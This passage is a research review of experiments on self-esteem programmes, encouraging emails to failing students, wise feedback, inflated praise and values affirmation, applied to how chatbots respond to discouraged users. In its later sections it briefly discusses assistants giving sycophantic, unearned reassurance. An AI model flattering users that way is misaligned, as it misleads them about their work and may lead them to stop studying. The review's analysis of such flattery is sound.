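Evaluative conditioning is meant to make people associate themselves with pleasant feelings, without examining their beliefs. They watch a screen on which "I" or "me" repeatedly appears, followed by a smiley face or a word such as "intelligent". Most experiments consist of a single session.

Niveau and colleagues pooled 14 results and found a small effect of 0.25, whereas an earlier meta-analysis by Hofmann and colleagues found no significant effect. Individual experiments differ in which measures of self-esteem change. In three studies by Maricutoiu and colleagues, people who had the conditioning scored 0.40 to 0.52 higher on the Rosenberg scale than a placebo group. The two groups hardly differed on an indirect test of self-esteem, which measures how much people like their own initials.

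Versluis and colleagues concluded from three experiments that conditioning with words shown too briefly to notice does not affect self-esteem. In the first experiment, the effect on an indirect test was 0.35 straight after the session and −0.09 about two hours later.

### Which programmes did better

The adult meta-analysis allows a rough comparison of methods. The last column gives the range of average effects reasonably compatible with the data.

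| Type of programme | Results pooled | Average effect | 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mindfulness or relaxation | 3 | 0.62 | 0.29 to 0.95 |
| Art therapy | 7 | 0.60 | 0.36 to 0.83 |
| CBT | 24 | 0.51 | 0.39 to 0.62 |
| Support groups | 3 | 0.43 | 0.07 to 0.79 |
| Teaching people about their problem | 8 | 0.40 | 0.22 to 0.58 |
| Gratitude, compassion and similar exercises | 6 | 0.29 | 0.07 to 0.50 |
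| Evaluative conditioning | 14 | 0.25 | 0.09 to 0.41 |
| Recalling successes and rethinking bad memories | 13 | 0.24 | 0.09 to 0.39 |
| Physical activity | 4 | 0.23 | 0.01 to 0.46 |
| Repeating positive statements about oneself | 4 | 0.19 | −0.06 to 0.45 |

CBT has the most convincing record. The two methods above it rest on few results, and the figure for mindfulness drops to 0.39 after a correction for unpublished studies. Positive statements come last, but the evidence on them is limited and contradictory. In Clore and Gaynor's study, which had groups of ten people, self-esteem rose by 1.76 standard deviations with positive statements and by 1.57 with CBT. Niveau and colleagues removed extreme results before averaging, which probably explains why their figure for positive statements is so much lower.

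Programmes had larger effects in groups (0.44) than in individual sessions (0.31), and face to face (0.40) than online (0.24). People with psychiatric conditions gained more (0.45) than healthy people (0.28). A chatbot talking to a healthy user falls in the category with the smaller effect in all three comparisons. However, these factors overlap, and group programmes no longer did better once the researchers adjusted for each study's type of comparison group. Only 12 results came from online programmes.

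The measured effect depended heavily on the comparison group. Programmes had an average effect of 0.47 when the other participants were on a waiting list, had their usual care or did nothing. The effect was 0.26 when the others did some other activity, and 0.20 when they received a placebo they might have mistaken for the real programme. Attention from a researcher and the expectation of feeling better may therefore account for a good part of the gain. Trials of CBT often used waiting lists, whereas conditioning experiments usually used placebos, so some of CBT's lead over conditioning may come from a weaker comparison group.

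### How solid the gains are

Many of the studies were small. Samples in the adult meta-analysis averaged 63 people, and the smallest had four. Small studies produce erratic results, and researchers are more likely to publish the impressive ones. Waite, McManus and Shafran reported an effect of 2.80 for CBT in a trial with 22 people, while Lecomte and colleagues found 0.13 in a trial with 95 psychiatric patients. When Niveau and colleagues added estimates for 20 results that seemed to be missing from the literature, the overall effect fell from 0.38 to 0.29.

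Poor methods don't seem to explain the remaining effect in adults. The studies that Niveau and colleagues rated as good had an average effect of 0.53, compared with 0.34 for the poor ones, although the difference could be due to chance. In the older research on children, by contrast, Haney found a smaller effect in programmes that followed standardised procedures (0.14) than in the rest (0.33). Only one programme met her combined criteria for good methods, and its effect was zero.

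Almost all of this research relies on self-reports. Someone who has spent ten weeks learning to question the thought "I am no good at all" knows which answer her therapist hopes for. Indirect tests are harder to slant, but they have serious flaws of their own and don't always agree with the questionnaires. When Wegener and colleagues followed patients in treatment for major depression, the patients' scores on the Rosenberg scale rose by 0.75 standard deviations, but their liking for the letters of their own names, an indirect measure of self-esteem, fell by 0.89. In a trial by Ritter and colleagues with socially anxious patients, both kinds of score rose.

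The gains seem to last in studies that followed participants up. Niveau and colleagues found no significant decline over periods of up to a year, and O'Mara's team found that children's gains held at follow-ups between three weeks and 14 months after a programme ended. But many studies had no follow-up, and some that did were missing data from most of their participants by then. Pack and Condren measured 50 people at the end of a CBT group and found a rise of 1.11. Three months later they had data from only 16, whose scores were 0.77 above where they had started. The people who had gained least may have been the least likely to return the questionnaire.

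### Depression, behaviour and school results

The best evidence of a wider benefit is for depression. In the studies that Kolubinski and colleagues pooled, therapy based on Fennell's model reduced depressive symptoms by about as much as it raised self-esteem. They also noted that it is unclear whether this therapy differs from therapy for depression.

Higher self-esteem could be a result of recovery from depression and not its cause, since people who stop being depressed presumably think better of themselves. *Effect of psychotherapy for adult depression on self-esteem* (Bhattacharya, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) pooled 19 trials with 3,423 participants. Therapy for depression reduced depression (effect size 0.95) and raised self-esteem (0.63), and the trials with the largest falls in depression tended to have the largest rises in self-esteem. The trials varied enormously, and only six had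 a low risk of bias.

Haney and Durlak found that children's behaviour and school performance improved along with their self-esteem, but said researchers still had to work out whether one change caused the other. A programme that teaches a boy to settle quarrels could improve his behaviour and his opinion of himself separately. To isolate the effect of self-esteem, researchers would need a method that raises it without changing anything else. Evaluative conditioning comes closest, but its effect is small and might not last more than a few hours.

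### From therapy to an assistant's replies

The therapy trials predate ChatGPT and tested whole courses of treatment, so they can't show which part of CBT raises self-esteem. Niveau and colleagues could not identify an ingredient that all the successful programmes shared. Still, the method with the strongest record has people collect evidence and change a belief to fit it, and an assistant could help with that.

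The student who failed her statistics exam told a chatbot that she was too stupid for the course. The chatbot could ask which topics she lost the most marks on, then suggest a practice problem and have her write down how she expects to do before she tries it. This would let her test her belief, which just praising her ability would not. If she solves the problem, she has a reason to doubt that she is stupid, and if she doesn't, she and the chatbot can look for the step where she went wrong.

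## Encouraging messages sent to failing students

Many affirming replies encourage the user without giving them any way to check whether the encouragement is justified. In the closest older experiment, psychologists emailed encouragement every week to students who had done badly in an exam. *Attempting to Improve the Academic Performance of Struggling College Students* (Forsyth, Lawrence et al., 2007) reports that the weakest students then did much worse. Baumeister was one of the four researchers, and his 2003 review had already cited the result as evidence against boosting self-esteem. But the experiment was small, and nobody appears to have published a direct replication.

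### Six weeks of emails

After the first exam in a large introductory psychology course, the researchers invited students who had scored below 80% (a C, D or F) to join a study. Ninety agreed in return for course credit. Half had a C and half had a D or an F. The researchers told them the study was about communication and the use of email.

For six weeks, every student received a weekly email with a review question about the course, and had to acknowledge it within 24 hours. The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of three versions. The first contained only the review question, the second added a message about self-esteem, and the third added one about taking responsibility.

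In the first self-esteem message, the researchers wrote that students often lose confidence when they get a test back and think "I can't do this" or "I'm worthless". They added that students with high self-esteem get better grades, and ended with "Hold your head—and your self-esteem—high." In the first responsibility message, they wrote that students tend to blame poor scores on the test or the professor, and ended with "Take personal control of your performance."

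The researchers expected both kinds of message to help. People with high self-esteem tend to keep trying after a failure, and similar messages about responsibility had raised failing students' grades in a 1987 experiment by Noel, Forsyth and Kelley.

Neither kind of message helped. The D and F students who received the self-esteem messages averaged 57% on the first exam, which was close to a pass, and 38% on the final. The scores of D and F students in the other two groups did not change. C students' scores fell somewhat whichever emails they received, and the class average fell from 74.8% to 69.0%.

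### Did the messages remove a reason to work?

Forsyth and colleagues suggest that the self-esteem messages persuaded students to think well of themselves whatever their marks, which would leave them less reason to revise, as the 2003 review had argued. They add that weak students may protect their self-esteem best by putting in less effort and caring less about grades. They call this explanation only "conceivable".

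This explanation is right only if the messages raised the students' self-esteem and the students studied less as a result. The evidence that the messages raised self-esteem is weak. In the last email, the researchers asked students how far they agreed with two statements about feeling good about themselves. On a five-point scale, the average was 4.3 in the self-esteem group, 3.9 in the group that received only review questions and 3.7 in the responsibility group. These differences could have arisen by chance (p was about 0.11), and 17 students did not answer. Many of the others chose the highest rating, so the questions could have missed a real increase.

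The researchers did not measure how much anyone studied, so there is no evidence for the second step. Students with higher self-esteem also did not do worse in the final exam. Once the researchers controlled for first-exam scores, the correlation between self-esteem and the final score was 0.09, which they could not distinguish from zero.

The self-esteem messages had a clearer effect on students' sense of control over their grades, which averaged 4.8 in that group and 4.3 in the group that received only review questions. The average was 4.5 in the group that received messages about responsibility, which were meant to increase students' sense of control. Students who felt in control may have become complacent, which would lower their marks without any change in self-esteem.

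The wording of the emails may also have done harm. A student who had just failed might have recognised her own thoughts in "I'm worthless" and felt worse. Or the claim about better grades might have led her to think she could pass by keeping her self-esteem high. The experiment cannot separate these possibilities, so even if the emails lowered marks, it is poor evidence that self-esteem itself lowers them.

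### How much 86 students can show

Four students withdrew, which left 86 in the analysis and about 15 D and F students in each group. In a group that small, a few people can change the average a great deal. If five of 15 students had given up and scored zero while the other ten stayed at 57%, the average would have fallen to 38%, the same as if all 15 had lost 19 points. Forsyth and colleagues report only the averages, so readers cannot tell whether the emails affected most of the group or only a few students.

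The key statistical test was whether the change between exams depended on both the type of email and the student's first grade. The researchers report p = .05, or 0.051 when calculated more precisely from their figures. If the emails made no difference, chance would produce a pattern this strong about one time in twenty. The analysis also included sex, bringing it to four factors. These factors and their combinations made 15 possible effects, so a borderline result for one of them is not very surprising.

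Some details make the result harder to dismiss. The self-esteem group's scores fell by a statistically significant amount, and that group did significantly worse than the other two. Students selected for a bad result also tend to improve a little next time, because some of them were unlucky the first time, so the D and F students' scores should have risen.

The messages about responsibility did not help in 2007, although similar ones had in 1987. Since the result of that small classroom experiment did not hold up when Forsyth tried the idea again, the harmful effect of the self-esteem messages might not hold up either. The researchers wrote that they could not ethically justify repeating an experiment that might lower students' grades, and asked others with relevant data to come forward. Their result is a reason to be careful about encouraging failing students in this way, but it does not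 establish that doing so is harmful.

### A larger trial in Hungary

Keller and Szakál (2021), in *Not just words! Effects of a light-touch randomized encouragement intervention*, tested a different message on 15,539 students at the University of Szeged. At 8 p.m. the day before an exam, the university emailed students that they already had "many successful exams" behind them and that it hoped they would succeed again. A similar text message followed at 7 a.m. on the day of the exam. The researchers randomly chose whether each student received the encouragement before the first or second exam of the session. Before the other exam, the student received only an invitation to a short survey.

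Encouragement before the first exam raised grades by 0.017 points on a five-point scale, an effect size of 0.011. The researchers could not distinguish this from zero, even though the trial was large enough to detect an effect of 0.03. Among the students who answered the survey, though, those who received encouragement were slightly more confident that they would do well.

The researchers had expected weaker students to benefit most, but only stronger students got better grades, and the gain was tiny. This difference between the groups was one of ten they had planned to explore, so it could be due to chance. In an earlier, small Swiss trial by Behncke, students scored higher when their teacher read a similar sentence aloud before the exam. Small trials of encouragement have now had opposite results, while the one very large trial found almost no effect on grades.

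The Hungarian trial does not show that Forsyth and colleagues were wrong, though. An encouraging email read the night before an exam can't reduce studying by much, because little study time is left. The statement about past exams was also true of every recipient, since all had passed exams to enter the university. Praise that depends on the latest result may work differently. Park and colleagues (2024), in *Positive Feedback as a Lever to Boost Students' STEM Outcomes*, matched short comments to students' calculus scores and found gains in confidence, but only an indirect link to grades.

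### Criticism with high standards and an assurance

Other psychologists have combined reassurance with criticism of a particular piece of work, an approach they call wise feedback. The teacher gives detailed criticism, explains that it reflects high standards, and assures the student that he or she can meet them. The idea came from research on mistrust between students and teachers. When a white teacher criticises an African American student's essay, the student may wonder whether the teacher is trying to help or is prejudiced. Wise feedback gives the student a reason to believe that the teacher wants to help.

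In laboratory experiments with university students in the late 1990s, Geoffrey Cohen and colleagues compared wise feedback with criticism that began with praise. Wise feedback made African American students less likely to suspect the critic of bias and more motivated to revise their essays. Praise before the criticism was no better than criticism alone. Criticism that only mentioned high standards, or only assured students that they could do better, was not enough either.

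Yeager, Purdie-Vaughns and colleagues (2014), in *Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust*, tested the method in a middle school in the north-eastern United States. In two successive years, 44 seventh-graders, half of them African American and half white, wrote an essay about a personal hero. Their teachers, all white, corrected mistakes and added suggestions such as "Tell a story, give an example".

The researchers then randomly attached one of two notes in the teacher's handwriting to each essay. In the wise note, the teacher explained the comments by writing "I have very high expectations and I know that you can reach them". In the neutral note, the teacher wrote that the comments were there "so that you'll have feedback on your paper". The teachers did not know which pupils had received which note. Revision was optional in the first year. In the second year the teachers required it, and about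 four in five pupils revised their essays.

| Result | Wise note | Neutral note |
| --- | --- | --- |
| African American pupils who revised (first year) | 7 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| White pupils who revised (first year) | 9 of 11 | 7 of 11 |
| African American pupils' final score out of 15 (second year) | 11.50 | 9.33 |
| White pupils' final score out of 15 (second year) | 12.13 | 11.55 |

The effects were statistically significant among African American pupils but not among white pupils, and were largest among African American pupils who had trusted the school least. In the second year, pupils in both groups also made more of the corrections their teachers had suggested. Independent markers, who did not know which note a pupil had received, confirmed that the African American pupils' essays were better.

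These samples are as small as the groups in the email experiment. Among African American pupils in the first year, the difference is four children. It was significant after the researchers adjusted for sex, teacher and the quality of the first draft, but without those adjustments, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. The similar result in the second year makes chance a less likely explanation, although the school and teachers were the same.

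Yeager and colleagues included only pupils with B and C averages. They left out D and F pupils because the note might have seemed insincere to children whose record gave the teacher little reason for high expectations. Their experiments therefore do not show that wise feedback would have helped the students whose marks fell in the email experiment.

### Later tests of wise feedback

In 2017 Yeager and colleagues reported that the benefits had lasted. According to UT Austin, where Yeager works, African American pupils who received the wise note had fewer disciplinary incidents the next year and were more likely to go to college over five years later. But there were 88 pupils, according to the Society for Research in Child Development. They are probably the same two groups of 44, in which case the follow-up is not an independent replication.

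*Wise feedback and trust in higher education* (2024) describes the first conceptual replication, which tested the same idea in a different setting. The 94 undergraduates received either a wise message or a neutral one, and the wise message did not produce the earlier benefits. Trust was high in both groups from the start. This may explain the result, since a message meant to overcome mistrust can do little for students who already trust their teachers. If so, wise feedback helps fewer people than its reputation suggests.

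Training teachers to give wise feedback has not yet improved exam results either. *Improving Student-Teacher Relationships Through Feedback* (Kalkstein, Walton and colleagues, 2025) describes two randomised trials of a short online course for American high-school teachers. Neither trial found an overall effect on students' exam scores, though the pandemic disrupted the exams in the second. In the first trial, only 37% of the teachers who began the course finished it, and only 20% wrote a practice note that met all the criteria for wise feedback, compared with 39% in the second trial. Many students probably never received wise feedback, so the trials were weak tests of the feedback itself.

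When the researchers spoke to teachers between the trials, they learned that many had taken wise feedback to mean simple encouragement, such as "I know you can do it!" A student who reads this still doesn't know why the teacher criticised her work, and may suspect that the teacher thinks she is stupid.

### Emails and chatbot replies

The self-esteem emails resemble a chatbot's reassurance. Students received them in writing, repeatedly, after a disappointment. The encouragement was also unrelated to the quality of their work, so a student could have read all six emails without learning what she had got wrong.

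But the students hadn't asked for the emails, and everyone in the group received the same ones. A chatbot user usually starts the conversation, describes her own situation and gets a reply that refers to it. The student who failed her statistics exam might more readily believe a chatbot that mentions her exam and her quarrel than a mass email. That could make the reassurance better at keeping up her hopes, or at persuading her that she doesn't need to revise. She can also ask for reassurance several times in one evening, whereas the psychology students received it once a week.

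An assistant could give wise feedback instead, since it can comment on a student's work in detail. The assurance is harder to get right. The middle school pupils' teacher had taught them for months and would read their next draft. A chatbot may have seen only one piece of a student's work, and giving every user the same assurance is sycophantic. It would have better grounds for assuring a student who had worked through similar problems with it for several weeks and learned to correct her own mistakes.

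## Inflated praise and positive self-statements

Adults give their strongest praise to children who seem to think badly of themselves. Some psychologists believe this backfires, because a child who hears that she did "incredibly" well may become afraid to try anything harder. Others believe that adults with low self-esteem may feel worse after repeating compliments to themselves. If these claims are right, flattery from an assistant could harm the users who most want reassurance. But the experiments behind these claims are small, and larger ones have failed to reproduce some of the best-known results.

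### Who receives inflated praise

In *That's not Just Beautiful—That's Incredibly Beautiful!*, Brummelman, Thomaes and colleagues (2014) asked 712 adults, mostly Dutch parents, to read about six imaginary children. Three of the children liked themselves and three were often unhappy with themselves. Each had just made a drawing, solved a maths problem or played the piano, and the adults wrote down what they would say. Their praise was inflated 33% of the time for children with low self-esteem and 18% of the time for the others.

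The researchers then filmed 114 parents at home while they gave their child 12 maths exercises. Parents praised their child six times on average in about five minutes, and a quarter of this praise was inflated. They gave more inflated praise to children with lower self-esteem, even after the researchers allowed for how many answers were right. These children also got slightly fewer answers right, but how often parents gave inflated praise was unrelated to the number of right answers.

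The researchers counted any praise with a word like "incredibly" or "perfect" as inflated, so some of the praise they called inflated may have been deserved.

### The Van Gogh experiment

Brummelman's team tested the effects of inflated praise on 240 children aged 8 to 12 at a Dutch science museum. The children filled in a self-esteem questionnaire and then copied Van Gogh's *Wild Roses*. An experimenter took each drawing away and brought back a handwritten note from a fictitious professional painter. One group read "You made an incredibly beautiful drawing!", another read the same sentence without "incredibly", and the third received a note with no praise.

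The children then chose what to draw next from four pairs of figures, with one easy and one hard figure in each pair. The experimenter told them that they might make many mistakes on the hard ones but would learn a lot. On average, they chose the hard figure in about two of the four pairs.

Neither kind of praise changed this average, but the effect of praise depended on the child's self-esteem. After inflated praise, children with lower self-esteem chose fewer hard figures than children with higher self-esteem, and after plain praise they chose more. Without praise, self-esteem made no difference. The effects were small. With inflated praise, children whose self-esteem was one standard deviation lower chose about 0.25 fewer hard figures on average.

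Brummelman and colleagues also calculated the levels of self-esteem at which the effects of inflated and plain praise differed significantly. Compared with plain praise, inflated praise discouraged children more than 1.3 standard deviations below the average for self-esteem and encouraged those more than 0.5 above it. If the scores followed a bell curve, only about one child in ten was below the lower limit, or about 24 children, eight for each kind of note. The finding that inflated praise does harm therefore depends heavily on the straight line the researchers fitted through all the children's scores.

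"Low" self-esteem is also relative here. The average score was 2.4 on a scale from 0 to 3, which puts the lower limit at about 1.9, still above the scale's midpoint of 1.5. Most of the children discouraged by inflated praise probably thought fairly well of themselves, so the experiment provides little evidence about children who dislike themselves.

A later virtual-reality experiment, *Parental praise and children's exploration*, partly supports these results. Children with lower self-esteem explored more after modest praise than after no praise, while inflated praise did not have this benefit. Modest praise made children with higher self-esteem explore less, which is consistent with the museum study, where it seemed to make them avoid hard drawings. The evidence that modest praise helps children with low self-esteem is therefore a little stronger than the evidence that inflated praise harms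 them.

### Inflated praise over time

In *When Parents' Praise Inflates, Children's Self-Esteem Deflates*, Brummelman, Nelemans and colleagues (2017) observed 120 Dutch parents with their children, aged 7 to 11, and followed the children over time. Children whose parents gave more inflated praise later had lower self-esteem, and those among them who already had high self-esteem tended to become more narcissistic. Plain praise predicted neither change.

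But this was not an experiment, and the earlier studies suggest another explanation. Parents give more inflated praise to children who seem unhappy with themselves. A mother may notice that her son is losing confidence before he admits it on a questionnaire and start telling him that everything he does is fantastic. His score would then fall even if her praise had no effect on him.

Strong praise and low self-esteem may each cause the other. In *The Praise Paradox*, Brummelman, Crocker and Bushman (2016) propose a downward spiral in which low self-esteem attracts strong praise, the praise makes the next failure more painful, and the child's lower spirits attract more praise. They explain that adults would not notice because a child who hears that she is brilliant usually smiles, and any harm comes later, when she struggles with something. The adult learns from the child's immediate reaction,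 much as an AI developer learns from a user's thumbs-up.

### Praise for ability and praise for effort

Praise varies in what it credits for a success, as well as in how strong it is. Mueller and Dweck (1998), in *Praise for Intelligence Can Undermine Children's Motivation and Performance*, gave 128 American fifth-graders ten pattern-completion puzzles. The experimenter told all the children that they had done very well, whatever their real scores. She then told some "You must be smart at these problems" and others "You must have worked hard at these problems", and said nothing more to a control group.

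The children then chose which kind of problems to do later. Some kinds would let them do well or look smart, while one would teach them a lot. Next they tried a much harder set, and the experimenter told them they had done a lot worse. Finally they did a third set, as easy as the first.

| Result | Praised for ability | No further praise | Praised for effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preferred problems that would let them do well or look smart | 67% | About half | 8% |
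| Wish to take the problems home after failing (1 to 6) | 3.25 | 4.30 | 4.53 |
| Enjoyment after failing (1 to 6) | 4.11 | 4.52 | 4.89 |
| Change in score from first to third set (out of 10) | −0.92 | +0.13 | +1.21 |

Mueller and Dweck concluded that children who are told a good score shows they are smart will take a bad score to mean they are not. After failing, children praised for ability blamed a lack of ability more than children praised for effort did. In a second experiment, with 51 children, the researchers asked about enjoyment and persistence before anyone had failed. The groups gave similar answers, so any harm from praising ability seems to appear only after a setback.

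The gap in scores between the two kinds of praise was about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large for a single sentence of praise. In *Does mindset affect children's ability, school achievement, or response to challenge?*, Li and Bates tried to reproduce it in three experiments with a total of 624 children in Harbin, China. In the first, which closely copied the original, children praised for effort scored about 0.24 standard deviations higher after the setback than children praised for ability, a difference that could have been due to chance (p = 0.064). The two groups were also equally likely to choose problems that would teach them something, whereas Mueller and Dweck had found that 92% of children praised for effort did so, compared with 33% of those praised for ability.

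The second experiment showed no effect on scores. In the third, children praised for effort did better on easy puzzles by 0.26 standard deviations, but not on hard ones. Li and Bates told another group that people cannot change their basic ability but can do hard things by working hard. This group gained more on the easy puzzles (0.36), although Mueller and Dweck's theory implies that it is harmful to believe ability is fixed. Li and Bates therefore suspect that any benefit comes from encouraging effort.

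They conclude that the theory has no support. That goes slightly too far for the effect of praise, since two of the three experiments found a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation in the predicted direction on easy puzzles. Such an effect would be about a fifth the size of the original. The children were also Chinese and heard translated praise, though Mueller and Dweck had found similar effects in several American ethnic groups.

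Other researchers have found benefits from praising effort or strategy, but not for everyone. *Not all praise is equal*, from Teachers College, Columbia University, describes an experiment by De Meester and colleagues (2022) in which 176 children succeeded at easy movement tasks and then failed at harder ones. Children praised for their perseverance later chose harder tasks than those given neutral praise. Corpus and Lepper (2007), in *The Effects of Person Versus Performance Praise on Children's Motivation*, found an advantage for this kind of praise among girls but not boys. Amemiya and Wang (2018) argued that adolescents may even take praise for effort as a sign that an adult thinks they lack ability.

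Telling assistants to praise effort would not solve the problem. A finished essay doesn't show how hard a student worked, so a chatbot that has seen only the essay can be as sycophantic in praising her effort as in telling her that she is smart.

### When feedback lowers performance

These experiments compare one kind of praise with another, or with no praise. *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) is a meta-analysis of research on feedback of all kinds, including criticism and plain scores. It covered 607 effects and 23,663 observations. Feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, but made it worse in more than a third of cases. Neither chance nor the difference between positive and negative feedback could explain this variation.

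Kluger and DeNisi proposed that feedback works less well when it draws people's attention away from the task and towards themselves. If a piano teacher tells a pupil that her left hand is late in the third bar, she thinks about her left hand, but if the teacher calls her a born musician, she may think about whether that is true. The results for praise fit this idea, with an average effect of 0.09 for feedback that included praise and 0.34 for feedback that did not. Feedback from a computer had a larger average effect than other feedback (0.41 against 0.23), but computers in 1996 rarely praised people's abilities.

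These averages come from different studies with different tasks, so something other than praise may explain part of the gap. They are still useful because they include adults and measure performance, whereas many experiments on praise measure only what people choose or how they feel.

### Repeating "I'm a lovable person"

Many self-help books advise people to praise themselves. Wood, Perunovic and Lee (2009), in *Positive self-statements*, suspected this might harm readers with low self-esteem. They first surveyed 249 students, half of whom said positive things to themselves fairly often. According to National Geographic's *The peril of positive thinking*, even students with low self-esteem found the practice helpful on the whole, though they were more likely to say it sometimes made them feel worse.

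Next, 68 students, half with high and half with low self-esteem, spent four minutes writing down their thoughts and feelings. Half of each group also heard a doorbell every 15 seconds and had to tell themselves "I'm a lovable person" each time it rang. Afterwards, all the students answered questions about their mood and how they felt about themselves at that moment. Among students with low self-esteem, those who had repeated the sentence felt worse than those who had not. Repeating it made students with high self-esteem feel better, but only to a limited degree.

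In another experiment, 116 students considered the same sentence. Some focused only on how it was true of them, and others on how it was both true and not true. Among students with low self-esteem, those who considered both sides felt better than those who considered only one. The experiment had no group that did neither, so it can't show whether the one-sided focus did harm or the balanced one helped.

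The measure of mood was also indirect. Neuroskeptic (2009) pointed out in *Does Self-Help Harm?* that the students gave gloomier answers to questions such as how likely a 30-year-old is to have a happy romance, rather than saying they felt worse. People in a bad mood tend to answer such questions pessimistically, but a student who has just spent four minutes wondering whether she is lovable might do so even if her mood has not changed. The measure of state self-esteem, in which students chose between pairs of words such as "valuable" and "useless", does not have this problem.

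Neuroskeptic also objected that people who buy a self-help book believe they are taking charge of their lives, and that this belief may help them whatever statement they repeat. Students who repeat a statement in a laboratory each time a doorbell sounds don't get that benefit.

### The attempt to replicate it

The original experiment split 68 students into four groups of only about 17 each. In *On the failure to replicate past findings regarding positive affirmations and self-esteem*, Flynn and Bordieri (2020) repeated the experiment with about 225 people. Positive statements made no difference to mood or state self-esteem, regardless of how much self-esteem people had to begin with.

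In a second experiment, with about 237 people, Flynn and Bordieri compared positive statements with writing about one's values. The two groups did not differ in mood, state self-esteem or progress towards a goal, immediately afterwards or three days later. This is weaker evidence, because the groups would also have looked alike if both exercises had helped equally.

The first experiment is stronger evidence. Wood and colleagues had recruited equal numbers of people with high and low self-esteem, which makes a difference between them easier to detect. Even so, an effect big enough to appear with 17 people per group should have left at least a trace in a sample more than three times as large. The original study therefore probably overestimated the effect, if it exists at all.

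More recent studies of longer practice do not suggest harm either. PsyPost's *The complex science of positive affirmations and why they occasionally backfire* describes a 2025 study of adults with symptoms of depression but no diagnosis. Those who wrote their own positive statements twice a day reported better self-esteem after 15 days than those who did not. They may have chosen statements they could believe, or expected the exercise to work.

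### Why praise might backfire

Of the several mechanisms psychologists have proposed for such effects, Brummelman and colleagues favour the idea that praise sets a standard. On this account, a child told that she has made an incredibly beautiful drawing feels that she has to make another one next time. If she doubts that she can, an easy figure is the safer choice, whereas a child with high self-esteem sees a chance to show off. This explanation fits the children's choices in the museum and an earlier study by Wood, Heimpel and colleagues (2005), in which very high test scores made people with low self-esteem worry about failing in future. Henderlong and Lepper (2002), in *The effects of praise on children's intrinsic motivation*, likewise concluded that sincere praise works best when it sets standards that a child can reach. But the researchers in the museum did not ask the children whether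 they felt under pressure, so the mechanism remains a guess.

In the museum experiment, children did not take inflated praise as a sign that the painter thought they had little talent, whatever their self-esteem. But children can take it as a sign of lower ability when another pupil receives it. In *You did incredibly well!*, 79% of children judged a pupil who received inflated praise to be less smart than one who received modest praise, and 83% thought the first pupil had put in more effort. Inflated praise might therefore lower a child's standing with her classmates even if she enjoys it.

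Wood and colleagues explained their results differently. They proposed that people accept messages fairly close to what they already believe, but argue against messages that are too far away and may end up more convinced of their original view. The notes students wrote during the four minutes are consistent with this. Students with low self-esteem were as likely to write that they were unlovable as that they were lovable, while the others mostly agreed with the sentence. The children in the museum found inflated praise just as sincere as plain praise, but this doesn't refute the explanation, because a child can dislike herself and still believe she draws well.

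If the problem is that a claim is too far from what a person already believes, smaller claims should be safer. Wood suggested that "I choose good gifts for people" may work better than "I'm a generous person", because it is specific and hard to dispute. For the student who failed her statistics exam, "you set up the second problem correctly" is a smaller claim than "you have a real gift for statistics", and she can check it.

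William Swann, a psychologist at the University of Texas, developed a third explanation, self-verification theory. According to the theory, people want others to see them as they see themselves, even when that view is unfavourable, because this makes the world more predictable and relationships smoother. Someone who thinks she is bad at statistics might feel that a tutor who calls her gifted doesn't know her and will soon be disappointed.

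In experiments by Swann, Stein-Seroussi and Giesler (1992), people chose whether to meet someone who had judged them favourably or someone who had judged them unfavourably. Those with negative views of themselves tended to choose the critic. But in an earlier experiment by Swann, Griffin and colleagues (1987), criticism made such people feel worse, even though they found it more accurate than praise.

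The theory explains people's choice of company better than it explains the results in this section. The children in the museum did not distrust the painter, and the students who repeated "I'm a lovable person" had no one else's opinion to consider. The theory might matter more over months of conversation with an assistant, when a user could come to feel that its praise doesn't match how she sees herself. If the 1987 result applies to chatbots, she may still enjoy the praise and give it a thumbs-up.

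### How much of the claim holds up

The best-supported finding is that adults give inflated praise to children who seem to have low self-esteem. The evidence comes from both written answers and parents' homes, but only in the Netherlands. Feedback research also provides good evidence that praise often does little to improve performance.

The evidence that praise harms people with low self-esteem is much weaker. For inflated praise, it comes from one experiment in which few children were in the affected range, and from a long-term study that can't separate cause from effect. The harm from positive self-statements disappeared in a larger sample, and the harm from praising ability shrank to a fraction of its size or vanished. The experiments with children give some reason to prefer plain praise for those with lower self-esteem, since they attempted more after hearing it. None of these experiments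 involved adults receiving praise from someone else, which is the situation closest to receiving praise from a chatbot.

Even if the harm is real, an assistant could not easily avoid it by adjusting its praise to the user, because it seldom knows the user's self-esteem. The student who calls herself too stupid for her course may have low self-esteem, or she may usually think well of herself and be having a bad evening. People who meet face to face also struggle to judge this. Talaifar and colleagues (2020) list people with low self-esteem among those whom others understand least, and report that several attempts to improve such understanding have failed.

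A wrong guess about a user's self-esteem could matter in either direction, since plain praise seemed to make children with high self-esteem less adventurous. An assistant can more easily judge the user's work. If a student pastes in a solution, the assistant can tell her which steps are right and how far she got, which is useful to her whatever she thinks of herself.

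## Writing about one's values

In values affirmation, people write about something that matters to them. Unlike even modest praise, this does not require anyone to judge them or their work. The first trials, in an American middle school, reported large gains in grades from a few minutes of writing, but only among African American pupils. Larger trials have mostly found small effects on grades or none.

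### Another source of worth

The theory behind the exercise comes from Claude Steele, an American social psychologist, who proposed in 1988 that people want to see themselves as good and capable overall. A failure threatens this view, and people may protect it by deciding that the subject doesn't matter, which gives them less reason to work at it. But people can think well of themselves without being good at everything. A student who can think only about having failed statistics will judge herself by that failure. If she has just been writing about her sister or her choir, she has another source of worth in mind, and the failure should hurt less.

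On this theory, affirmation can help without anyone disputing the failure. It also avoids the possible problem that people don't believe positive self-statements, because a student who writes that her family matters to her already believes it.

Steele later applied similar ideas to stereotypes. An African American pupil knows that some people think her group is less intelligent, so she may worry that a bad mark will seem to prove them right. The worry is stressful and can lower her marks. Psychologists call this stereotype threat, or more broadly identity threat. If it holds some pupils back, the exercise should help them more than others.

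### The first school experiments

Geoffrey Cohen, who had tested wise feedback in the 1990s, tried the exercise in a suburban middle school in the north-eastern United States. *Reducing the Racial Achievement Gap* (Cohen, Garcia and colleagues, 2006) reports two experiments with 243 seventh-graders, about half of them African American and half white.

Early in the autumn term, teachers gave each pupil an envelope containing a list of values, such as friendship, family and artistic talent. Half the pupils chose the value that mattered most to them and wrote a short paragraph about why. They also marked how far they agreed with statements such as "I care about these values". The other half chose the value that mattered least to them and wrote about why it might matter to someone else. The task took about 15 minutes. Pupils sealed their work in the envelope, and the teacher continued the lesson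 without knowing who had written what. Pupils did the exercise once in the first experiment and twice in the second, where they chose two or three values.

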